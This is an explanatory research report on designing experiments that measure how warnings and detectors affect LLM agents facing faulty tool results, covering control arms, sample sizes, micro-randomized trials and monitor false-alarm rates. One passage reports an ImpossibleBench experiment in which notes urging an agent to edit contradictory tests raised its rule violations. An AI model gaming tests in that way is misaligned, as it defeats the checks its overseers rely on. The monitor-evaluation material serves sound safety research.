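Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, analysed how a person should combine their own judgment with an alarm. An alarm should make the person readier to conclude that something is wrong, and silence should make them less ready. How far they should shift depends on how much more often the alarm sounds when there is a problem than when there isn't, so an alarm that always sounds should not shift their judgment at all.

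An ideal agent would therefore ignore the alarm in a constant warning and use only its content, such as the names of other tools. Harm comes from trusting an alarm too much, which in Meyer and Kuchar's calculations can make a person perform worse with a weak alarm than with none. The experiments they review mostly found that people made the opposite mistake, adjusting too little to informative alarms.

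None of the agent experiments described here compares the response to a first warning with the response to a tenth. The stripped constant warning had no detectable effect on ToolMaze, which could mean that agents learned to ignore it or that it never affected them. They can't have ignored the full version entirely, since Pro often switched to a tool that a warning had named.

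## Which arms to run and how to read them

Six arms, run on both faulted and clean tasks, can separate the effects of coverage, content and unnecessary warnings. Every arm should use the same system prompt, tools, tasks and model version. The episodes should run in the same period and in random order, as in Panthi and Abdelfattah's main experiment.

Comparing new results with an old baseline is risky. The full constant warning in the rerun would seem to have gained seven completions instead of two if it were compared with Flash's baseline from the four-arm study.

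### The six arms

| Arm | Results that carry a warning | Text |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | None | None |
| Detector-triggered | Those the detector flags | Fixed sentence and recovery-tool list |
| Matched placebo | The next result that passes the detector's rules after each flag | Same |
| Known-fault | Those the harness has corrupted | Same |
| Always-warn | All | Same |
| Always-warn, stripped | All | Fixed sentence only |

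The text has to be the same because a better message can look like better timing. *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared interventions at fixed intervals with interventions triggered by signs of bias in a model's reasoning. The triggered interventions also used a more targeted message, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing, as the paper acknowledges. Leins and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same reminders on both schedules.

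A seventh arm could attach the fixed sentence, without the list, only when the detector fires. It would show whether a warning alone helps when it flags a particular result, which the Outcome Monitors rerun did not settle. Alternatively, experimenters could name all the substitute tools in every arm's system prompt. No arm would then give the agent more information than another, and the stripped arm would be unnecessary.

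Another kind of placebo intervenes as often as the detector does, but regardless of the detector's predictions. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared one with a critic, a small language model that predicted during a run whether an agent would fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks without interventions, 51% with the critic and 49% with the placebo. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from intervening at all.

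A placebo of that kind can interrupt episodes that the critic would not have interrupted, so it may change coverage as well as timing. The delayed warning in the Outcome Monitors placebo avoids this.

### A warning at every injected fault

The known-fault arm is a proposal that follows from the margin formula, not an established control. It is possible because the experimenters inject the faults themselves, so the harness can identify the false results.

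When the agent calls a tool, the harness obtains the true response. If the task's fault applies to that call, the harness replaces the response with the corrupted text and attaches the warning. Otherwise, it passes on the response unchanged. If the fault is lasting, the agent gets the warning again whenever it repeats the call. The detector doesn't affect any of these steps.

The arm imitates a detector with perfect recall and no false alarms. It divides the margin into two parts:

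margin = (always-warn − known-fault) + (known-fault − detector-triggered).

The first difference is the effect of all the additional warnings, including those that arrive before the fault or after the agent has recovered from it. The second is the harm from the detector's missed faults, net of any effect of its false alarms.

Suppose that agents complete 30% of faulted tasks with the detector, 32% in the known-fault arm and 35% with constant warnings. Perfect detection would then add 2 points. The other 3 points of the 5-point gap between the detector and constant warnings come from warnings about sound results, which a detector could give only as false alarms.

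The 2 points needn't equal the coverage term (1 − *k*)*s* in the earlier formula. That term measures the effect of constant warnings in episodes where the detector is silent, whereas the known-fault arm warns only about faulty results in those episodes. The known-fault arm also covers faults that the detector misses in episodes where it warns about something else. The known-fault comparison is the more useful of the two for a team deciding whether to improve its detector.

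The experimenters have to define in advance what counts as a faulty result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) tested agents on τ-bench with several kinds of injected error. In one, a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking but leaves it unchanged. If the agent then looks up the booking, it gets an accurate record that exposes the error. The known-fault arm would flag only the false report. The always-warn arm would also flag the accurate record, and any harm from this would appear in the first difference.

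Errors can also spread to later results. If an agent passes a false price to a currency converter, the converted price will be false even though the converter worked correctly. The simplest rule is to flag only results that the harness altered, and to treat warnings about later results as part of the always-warn arm's extra effect.

The harness must also record exactly what it delivered. Panthi and Abdelfattah discarded their first test of production-style faults after an audit found that only 58% of the injections had hit the intended tool and that the harness hadn't recorded the text the agent received.

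Even a correctly placed fault may never reach the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two kinds of fault took effect only if the agent called the affected tool, which happened in 71% and 74% of episodes. Episodes in which the fault never took effect should stay in the main count. A warning can change which tools an agent calls, so dropping them would leave a different set of tasks in each arm.

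Other studies have used perfect knowledge to answer different questions. Vasudev and colleagues estimated what the critic could achieve if the system intervened only in episodes that would otherwise fail. This ideal critic added 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. It relies on knowing how the episode will end, whereas the known-fault arm uses only the fact that a result is false, so it would also warn an agent that was going to recover unaided. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) assumed that every check an agent made would return the right answer, so the quality of the intervention could not limit the result.

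### Clean tasks in every arm

All six arms should run on clean tasks too. The known-fault arm never warns there, so it duplicates the no-warning arm, and any difference between the two shows how much results vary by chance. That variation can be large. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time.

Clean tasks matter most for the always-warn arm, partly because that arm always warns at the first result. In another condition, Vasudev and colleagues left the agent's action in place and added a message saying that the critic considered failure likely. On HotPotQA, which had no injected faults, this reduced the success rate from 64.0% to 34.7% for MiniMax M2.1, from 57.0% to 51.3% for Qwen-3-8B, and from 70.3% to 67.3% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in episodes where the agent would otherwise have succeeded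 immediately.

The Outcome Monitors sentence is less discouraging than a message that predicts failure, so showing it constantly may do less damage. But the difference between MiniMax and GLM is a good reason to report each model separately. If early warnings prove harmful, it would also be worth testing a variant of the always-warn arm that starts at the third result.

### Logging the detector without acting on it

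The detector should run in every arm, even those that don't use its verdict, so that researchers can identify the silent tasks from its log. In a similar design by Leins and colleagues, language-model judges rated every conversation, including those in the control group, and a separate part of the system gave the reminders.

Splitting each arm's episodes by whether the detector fired, then comparing the arms within each group, can give badly wrong answers. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intervention changes an agent's later actions and how many further occasions for intervention arise. A warning can therefore change whether the detector fires later.

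In an invented example with 100 faulted tasks, the detector would fire on 80 and stay silent on 20 if the agent received no warnings. Agents complete 4 of those 20 tasks without warnings and 5 with constant warnings. On 10 of the other 80 tasks, an early constant warning leads the agent to choose a different tool, so it never encounters the fault and finishes the task. The detector has nothing to flag in those 10 episodes.

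The "silent" group contains 30 episodes with 15 successes in the always-warn arm, and 20 episodes with 4 successes in the detector-triggered arm. Constant warnings truly raise completion on silent tasks by 5 points, but these counts make the gain look like 30 points, from 20% to 50%. Nearly all the rescues came on tasks where the detector works, yet a team might conclude that better recall would close most of the margin.

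The remedy is to classify the tasks by the detector's log in the no-warning arm and use the same groups for all arms. One run per task is an imperfect guide, because an agent may take a different path the next time. He et al. found that the same injected error can lead to different situations. In 44 runs, an agent both relied on false information and saw evidence against it. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 of those runs and afterwards in 27. Running the no-warning arm several times would show how often the detector fires on each task. Randomising each warning separately would also avoid the problem.

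### How many tasks

The controls in Outcome Monitors had 80% power to detect an effect of about 18 points, meaning that a real effect of that size would give a significant result 80% of the time.

For a McNemar test, the number of pairs needed depends on the true difference in completion *g* and on the share *q* of pairs that are wins or losses. A standard approximation for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

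*N* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *g*²))² / *g*².

An experiment needs about 470 pairs to detect a difference of 5 percentage points when 15% of pairs are wins or losses. Detecting a difference half that size takes roughly four times as many pairs.

| Pairs that are wins or losses | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 80 |
| 15% | 1,310 | 470 | 120 |
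| 25% | 2,180 | 780 | 190 |

The formula assumes independent pairs, but the 114 pairs in the Outcome Monitors controls came from 57 tasks and two models. If 4.4% of pairs are losses, as in the study of clean tasks, the smallest detectable effect is about 12 points with 114 independent pairs and about 19 points with 57. Panthi and Abdelfattah's simulated figure is closer to 19, so it seems safer to count tasks than pairs when planning a study.

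A small pilot can provide a value for *q*. Vasudev and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 tasks, and ran one with 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated environment. The interventions rescued about 12% of the episodes that would have failed and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded. At these rates, intervening helps only if agents fail more than 82% of the time (0.56/0.68). The agents failed 89% of the time, so the pilot predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best method gained 2.8 points.

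The published rates fit a pilot of 150 episodes with 16 wins and 9 losses. That puts *q* at about 17%, which is precise enough to choose a sample size. The estimate of harm is much less precise because it comes from only 16 episodes that would have succeeded. Its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 80%.

The supply of tasks is a bigger obstacle than money. Six arms with 470 faulted and 470 clean tasks would require 5,640 episodes and cost about $65 at the prices of the earlier Outcome Monitors studies, but ToolMaze has only 400 tasks. Experimenters could use both silent-fault versions of each task or add more models, though neither would provide as much evidence as new tasks.

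Researchers should also choose their main comparisons in advance. Six arms allow 15 comparisons, and if the tests were independent, testing all of them at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 54% of the time. In the four-arm study, Panthi and Abdelfattah specified beforehand that their main comparison was between the detector and the placebo.

### Showing that a detector is no worse

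A developer may only want to show that a detector does about as well as constant warnings, with far fewer warnings. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show this. The developer first has to decide how large a loss would be acceptable. Medical statisticians call this limit the non-inferiority margin, but "tolerance" avoids confusion with the margin between the arms. The detector passes if the entire 95% interval for the always-warn arm's margin over the detector arm is below the tolerance.

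In the four-arm study, the upper end of the margin's interval is between 17 and 23 points, depending on which combination of wins and losses occurred. The detector would therefore have failed with any tolerance below 17 points.

Researchers have to fix the tolerance before they see the interval, because afterwards they can always choose a number just above its upper end. For example, the interval for the detector's advantage over the placebo ended at 6.14 points. The placebo counts as "no worse" than the detector with a tolerance of 7, but the result is inconclusive with a tolerance of 5.

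A tolerance can also be too large. In the rerun, the full constant warning gained 12.28 points over no warning. If that is its true effect, even a detector that never fired would pass with a tolerance of 15 points and enough tasks. The tolerance should therefore be well below the constant warning's gain.

If the two arms are truly equal and 15% of pairs are wins or losses, a test with a tolerance of 5 points needs about 470 pairs for 80% power. If the detector is really 2 points worse, the test needs about 1,300 pairs.

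### Reading the pattern of results

In this table, "equal" means that the interval for the difference lies within a tolerance fixed in advance. If the interval is wider than the tolerance, the result is inconclusive.

| Result on faulted tasks | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Always-warn above detector, placebo equal to detector | A short delay doesn't matter. The advantage comes from coverage, extra warnings or content, and the other arms have to show which. |
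| Known-fault above detector, always-warn equal to known-fault | Missed faults explain the margin, so better recall should help. |
| Known-fault equal to detector, always-warn above both | Better recall won't close the margin. Extra warnings or the information in them are responsible. |
| Always-warn above no warning, but equal to it once stripped | The constant arm's gain depends on the added information. Give that information to every arm and test again. |
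| Stripped always-warn above no warning | General caution helps. Test a permanent sentence in the system prompt, which may be enough. |
| Known-fault above always-warn | Unnecessary warnings do harm even when there is a fault, so a low false-positive rate is valuable. |
| Known-fault equal to no warning | The warning fails even with perfect detection. Change its text, or withhold the faulty result. |
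| Detector above placebo | The moment of the warning matters. |

The Outcome Monitors studies come close to the first and fourth patterns, but their intervals are too wide to establish equality to within 5 points. Any advantage on faulted tasks still has to be weighed against the results on clean tasks, given the share of tasks expected to have faults.

### What to report

Readers can check these interpretations only if the experimenters publish more than completion rates.

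| Quantity | Outcome Monitors studies |
|---|---|
| Warnings per episode in each arm | One or two with the detector, ten or eleven with constant warnings |
| Recall coverage | 48 of 57 tasks in the four-arm study |
| Completions in each arm on tasks where the detector was silent | Not reported |
| Wins and losses for each comparison | Reported for detector against placebo, but not for always-warn against detector |
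| Wins and losses on clean tasks | Five of each with the detector, no always-warn arm |
| Clean episodes with a false warning | 14 of 114 |
| Faulted episodes in which the fault reached the agent | 301 of 320 in the test with production-style faults |

If the detector gives a score rather than a yes or no, the experimenters also have to choose a threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) argues that they should set it on separate data before the test and count false alarms and hits per task, because operators have to deal with false alarms task by task. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal state. On AgentDojo, with ten attempts per task counted as one case, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases. Other monitors had thresholds meant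 to allow 10% false alarms, but their rates on the test tasks were 18.7% and 20.0%.

A guarantee about false alarms also requires a minimum number of clean tasks. If experimenters set the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent clean tasks, the chance that more than 5% of future clean tasks will exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, *m* must be at least 59, and for a limit of 10%, at least 29. One of Gao's tests had only 23 clean cases, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never fired. Gao rightly doesn't count the lack of false alarms as a success.

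False alarms may also be concentrated in one part of the test. A text-based monitor in the same study gave false alarms in 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved Slack, the workplace messaging service. The overall rate would mislead an operator whose agents mostly use Slack.

For detectors that predict failures, the report should also include how early the warnings come. *PrefixGuard* (2026) gives this lead time alongside recall because improving one worsened the other in its monitors.

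Finally, cost matters because a constant warning is appealing partly for being cheap. In a separate comparison on 160 episodes, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that their detector's warnings raised completions from 29 to 53 and added 7% to the cost of running the agent. A second language model that reviewed each tool call in advance raised completions to 35 and added 498% to the cost.

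## Randomising each warning within an episode

Each arm in the six-arm design follows one rule from the first tool result to the last. In the design of Sawarni and colleagues, the harness randomises whether to intervene at every step where an intervention is possible. The same agent therefore gets an intervention at some steps and not at others, and those steps differ between two runs of the same task.

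Randomising each warning avoids the grouping problem that arises with fixed arms, where an early warning can change whether the detector fires later. Researchers group individual steps using only what the harness recorded before each coin toss, such as which tool the agent was about to call. The toss can't have affected those records, so the steps with and without a warning are comparable within each group.

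### Micro-randomized trials

The design comes from mobile health, where Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* for testing phone messages meant to help at a particular moment. Their motivating case was HeartSteps, an app for increasing physical activity. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes a 42-day HeartSteps trial with 37 adults. Up to five times a day, the app randomised whether to suggest a short walk, but it sent nothing if the sensors showed the person was already walking. One person could therefore contribute up to 210 randomised decisions.

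These trials usually measure an outcome soon after each message. In an example from *MCMTC*, an app randomly prompts people who are trying not to smoke, except when they are driving, and the outcome is whether they lapse in the next three hours. An agent's task has no such early result, because it succeeds or fails at the end. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the analysis to long-term outcomes, using habit formation in HeartSteps as its example. Sawarni and colleagues describe one of their quantities as closely related to these long-term effects.

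### Three quantities

Let *h* be everything on record just before a toss, including earlier interventions, and let *Y* be the outcome of the episode. A policy π is a rule that says, for any history, whether to intervene. The effect of intervening now, if later interventions follow π, is

*b*(*h*; π) = E[*Y*(1; π) − *Y*(0; π) | *h*],

where *Y*(1; π) is the outcome with an intervention at this step and *Y*(0; π) the outcome without one. Sawarni and colleagues call this difference a blip. To get the effect for a group *G* of steps, such as all attempts to cancel an order, they average it over the steps of that kind in the coin-toss episodes:

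τ(*G*; π) = E[sum of *b*(*h*; π) over steps in *G*] / E[number of steps in *G*].

This formula gives two of their three quantities. For τ(*G*; coin), the harness keeps tossing the coin after the step in question, and for τ(*G*; never), it doesn't intervene after that step.

The third quantity is the gain of a whole policy. If *V*(π) is the average outcome when π applies from start to finish, the gain from intervening at every step in *G* and nowhere else is

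Δ(*G*) = *V*(intervene in *G*) − *V*(never intervene).

The three can differ greatly. For example, a hypothetical agent receives three tool results per episode. The first warning with a recovery-tool list raises its completion rate by 15 points, whenever it comes, and further warnings add nothing.

| Quantity, over all three results | Value (points) |
|---|---|
| One warning, later ones random | 3.75 |
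| One warning, none later | 8.75 |
| Always warning, compared with never | 15 |

If later warnings are random, a given warning matters only when neither of the other two results has one. This happens a quarter of the time, so each warning adds 3.75 points on average. If there are no later warnings, the first warning adds the full 15 points, the second 7.5 on average and the third 3.75, because an earlier random warning may already have delivered the list. The three separate effects add up to 11.25 points in the first case and 26.25 in the second, and neither total equals the policy's gain.

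### Which quantities need a model

Randomisation alone is enough to estimate τ(*G*; coin). At even odds, one could compare the average outcome after steps in *G* with an intervention to the average after those without one. Sawarni and colleagues add a machine-learning prediction of each outcome to reduce the noise. Because they know the odds of every toss, a bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

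In principle, the other two quantities can also be estimated from the randomised episodes, under the usual assumptions that every toss the policy requires has some chance of occurring and that episodes don't affect one another. This means keeping only the episodes whose tosses match the policy. In the example with three results, one episode in eight matches always warning, and another one in eight matches never warning. When episodes are longer, hardly any match, so the researchers use a model.

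The model, called a structural nested mean model, assumes that the effect of an intervention is a weighted sum of recorded features. For the retail tasks, there were 24 of these, including the proposed tool and whether an earlier call had returned an error. The weights can differ between phases of the task. Once the model has estimated what each intervention was worth, every episode helps to evaluate every policy through

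*V*(π) = E[*Y* + sum of (π(*h*) − *A*) · *b*(*h*; π)],

where *A* is 1 if the harness intervened at that step and 0 if it didn't, and π(*h*) is what the policy would have done. The formula adds the effect of each intervention that the policy would have made and the coin didn't, and subtracts the effect of each that the coin made and the policy wouldn't have.

In the invented example, seven of eight coin-toss episodes contain at least one warning, so the average gain over no warnings across all eight is 13.125 points. For the always-warn policy, only an unwarned third result that follows two unwarned results needs a correction, because after an unwarned first or second result, a later warning would still deliver the list. The correction adds 15/8, or 1.875, points, which brings the total to the correct 15 points.

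A model that left out earlier warnings would get this wrong, because it would give the tenth list the same value as the first. Sawarni and colleagues say that their intervals for the modelled quantities are valid only if the model has the right form.

### Reviews and adversarial notes

In two of their three experiments, the intervention was a review of a tool call before the harness ran it, and in the third it was a note urging the agent to cheat. None tested warnings about tool results. All coin tosses were at even odds.

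The first experiment used τ-bench Retail. Sawarni and colleagues took 114 tasks, wrote a variant of each, and ran all 228 ten times per agent, giving 2,280 episodes each for GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve a call by the agent, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. With GPT-5 nano, reviews raised task success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. With Haiku, the average effect for calls that read data was close to zero, but reviews of calls that looked up a customer's account helped.

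In the retail experiment, the researchers also checked the model by running GPT-5 nano under nine policies, each of which reviewed one kind of call, for 456 episodes per policy. All nine estimated gains were above zero in both the model and the direct runs, and eight of the nine direct estimates lay inside the model's interval. This is encouraging, but none of the policies reviewed every call, so the check provides little evidence about a policy as extreme as always warning.

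ToolSandbox, the second benchmark, simulates a phone with 33 tools for tasks such as messaging and setting reminders. Each agent ran 129 scenarios in eight variants, three times each, for 3,096 episodes. The score allows partial credit. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call in the "time and calculations" group changed the score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls that construct a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

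The timestamp result may be real, but the researchers examined 49 groups and did not adjust their intervals for that number. Even if reviews had no effect in any group, about two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend treating such groups as candidates for a separate trial.

The third experiment used ImpossibleBench, in which some coding problems come with tests that contradict each other. Qwen3.5 Flash had six actions per problem and could submit code or report that the tests were inconsistent. After each of the first five failed submissions, it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The outcome was a detected violation, so a positive effect means more detected violations. The analysis covers 1,218 episodes.

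| When the agent received the note | Increase in violations (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| With fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| With 80% or more passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Each row is a randomised comparison, but the difference between two rows isn't, because agents that reached a fifth failure are a selected group that had not yet solved the problem, reported it or broken the rules. Another reason for the early effect to be smaller is that an agent that got a neutral note after its first failure could still get up to four adversarial ones, whereas the note after the fifth failure was always the last.

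In the retail experiment, the intervals are probably also somewhat too narrow for conclusions about new tasks, because Sawarni and colleagues treat every episode as independent although each task appears ten times. Panthi and Abdelfattah clustered by task for this reason.

### Tossing the coin for warnings

Sawarni and colleagues didn't run the following extension to warnings. After each tool call, the harness would log whether it had corrupted the result and whether the detector had flagged it, then toss a coin to decide whether to attach the fixed sentence and the recovery-tool list.

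Always-warn and the detector are then two policies, and the margin is the difference between their gains:

margin = Δ(all results) − Δ(flagged results).

The question about recall coverage becomes a question about the faulty results that the detector missed (group *M*). τ(*M*; coin) needs the fewest assumptions but answers this question poorly. At even odds, an agent that got no warning at a missed fault would have a 50% chance of one at the next result, and the matched placebo results suggested that such a short delay does little harm. If five results came before the fault and five after it, only one episode in 1,024 would have no other warning. τ(*M*; coin) could therefore be close to zero even if a single warning would have rescued many of these episodes.

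τ(*M*; never) is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it needs the model. It also averages over agents that have usually had several warnings before they reach the fault. A better solution is to change the odds. The design allows any probability strictly between zero and one, and the probability can depend on the history. With a 10% chance of a warning at sound results and 50% at faulty ones, about 35% of the agents in the same example would get no warning at any of the ten sound results.

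A simpler design would randomise warnings only at missed faults and attach no others. With a fault that occurs once, there would be one randomisation per episode and no later ones to model. At a recall of 80%, 1,000 episodes with faults would contain about 200 missed faults, half of them with a warning. If about a quarter of these episodes succeeded, the 95% interval for the warning's effect on the success rate would extend about 12 percentage points either side of the estimate. That is still wide, but the four-arm study had only nine silent tasks per model. Since the corrupted text is fixed, experimenters could also check in advance which faults the detector misses and run only those tasks.

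The design would help even more in measuring the harm of false warnings. Panthi and Abdelfattah's clean tasks produced 16 false warnings, so the interval for the harm per warned episode ran from about −43 to 43 points. If the harness had attached a warning to a random 10% of the roughly 1,140 results, it would have produced about 114 false warnings. The interval for the effect of one false warning would then extend about 9 points either side of the estimate, by a rough calculation that treats the episodes as independent.

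The same data could show whether agents stop responding to warnings. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a protocol for a trial of phone reminders, describes a plan to use repeated randomisation to look for such habituation. For agents, one could compare the effect of a warning at the fifth result, for example, between episodes with zero or one earlier warnings and episodes with three or four. If each result had an even chance of a warning, each group would make up about 31% of the episodes that reach a fifth result. Earlier warnings may affect which episodes get that far, so comparing the two groups is less reliable than comparing warned and unwarned episodes within one group.

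### Why always-warn still needs its own arm

The coin is much less useful for measuring the margin itself. In the rerun of the constant warning, Flash received about 10.8 tool results per episode. At even odds, the chance that all of them would carry a warning is

0.5¹⁰·⁸ ≈ 1/1,800.

To collect 100 such episodes, experimenters would have to run about 180,000. At the four-arm study's average price per episode, that would cost about $2,200, whereas 100 episodes in a separate always-warn arm would cost little more than a dollar. Episodes in which the warnings match the detector's verdict at every result would be just as rare, and so would episodes with no warnings.

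The figure of 1,800 assumes that all episodes have the same length. If half had 6 results and half had 16, about one in 128 would have warnings throughout, but nearly all of those would be short. They would be poor evidence of how constant warnings affect an agent on long tasks, where it receives the most warnings.

The model uses every episode, but it has to extrapolate. With 10.8 tosses per episode at even odds, most episodes would contain between three and eight warnings, and the model would have to predict from these what happens with none and with eleven. Even if every warning added the same amount and the model correctly assumed this, measuring the gain from always warning to the same precision would take about 11 times as many episodes as comparing two fixed arms. In general, the factor is the number of tosses per episode. If most of the benefit comes from the first recovery-tool list,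 as it may on ToolMaze, the assumption of equal effects is also wrong.

Biasing the coin makes only one extreme more common. If the harness attached each warning with probability 0.9, about 32% of episodes would have warnings throughout, but practically none would have no warnings. Experimenters could run one set of episodes with odds near always-warn and another with odds near the detector's verdicts, but that would be nearly the same as running fixed arms. It seems better to run the no-warning, detector-triggered and always-warn arms unchanged, and to add coin-toss episodes for the questions about single warnings.
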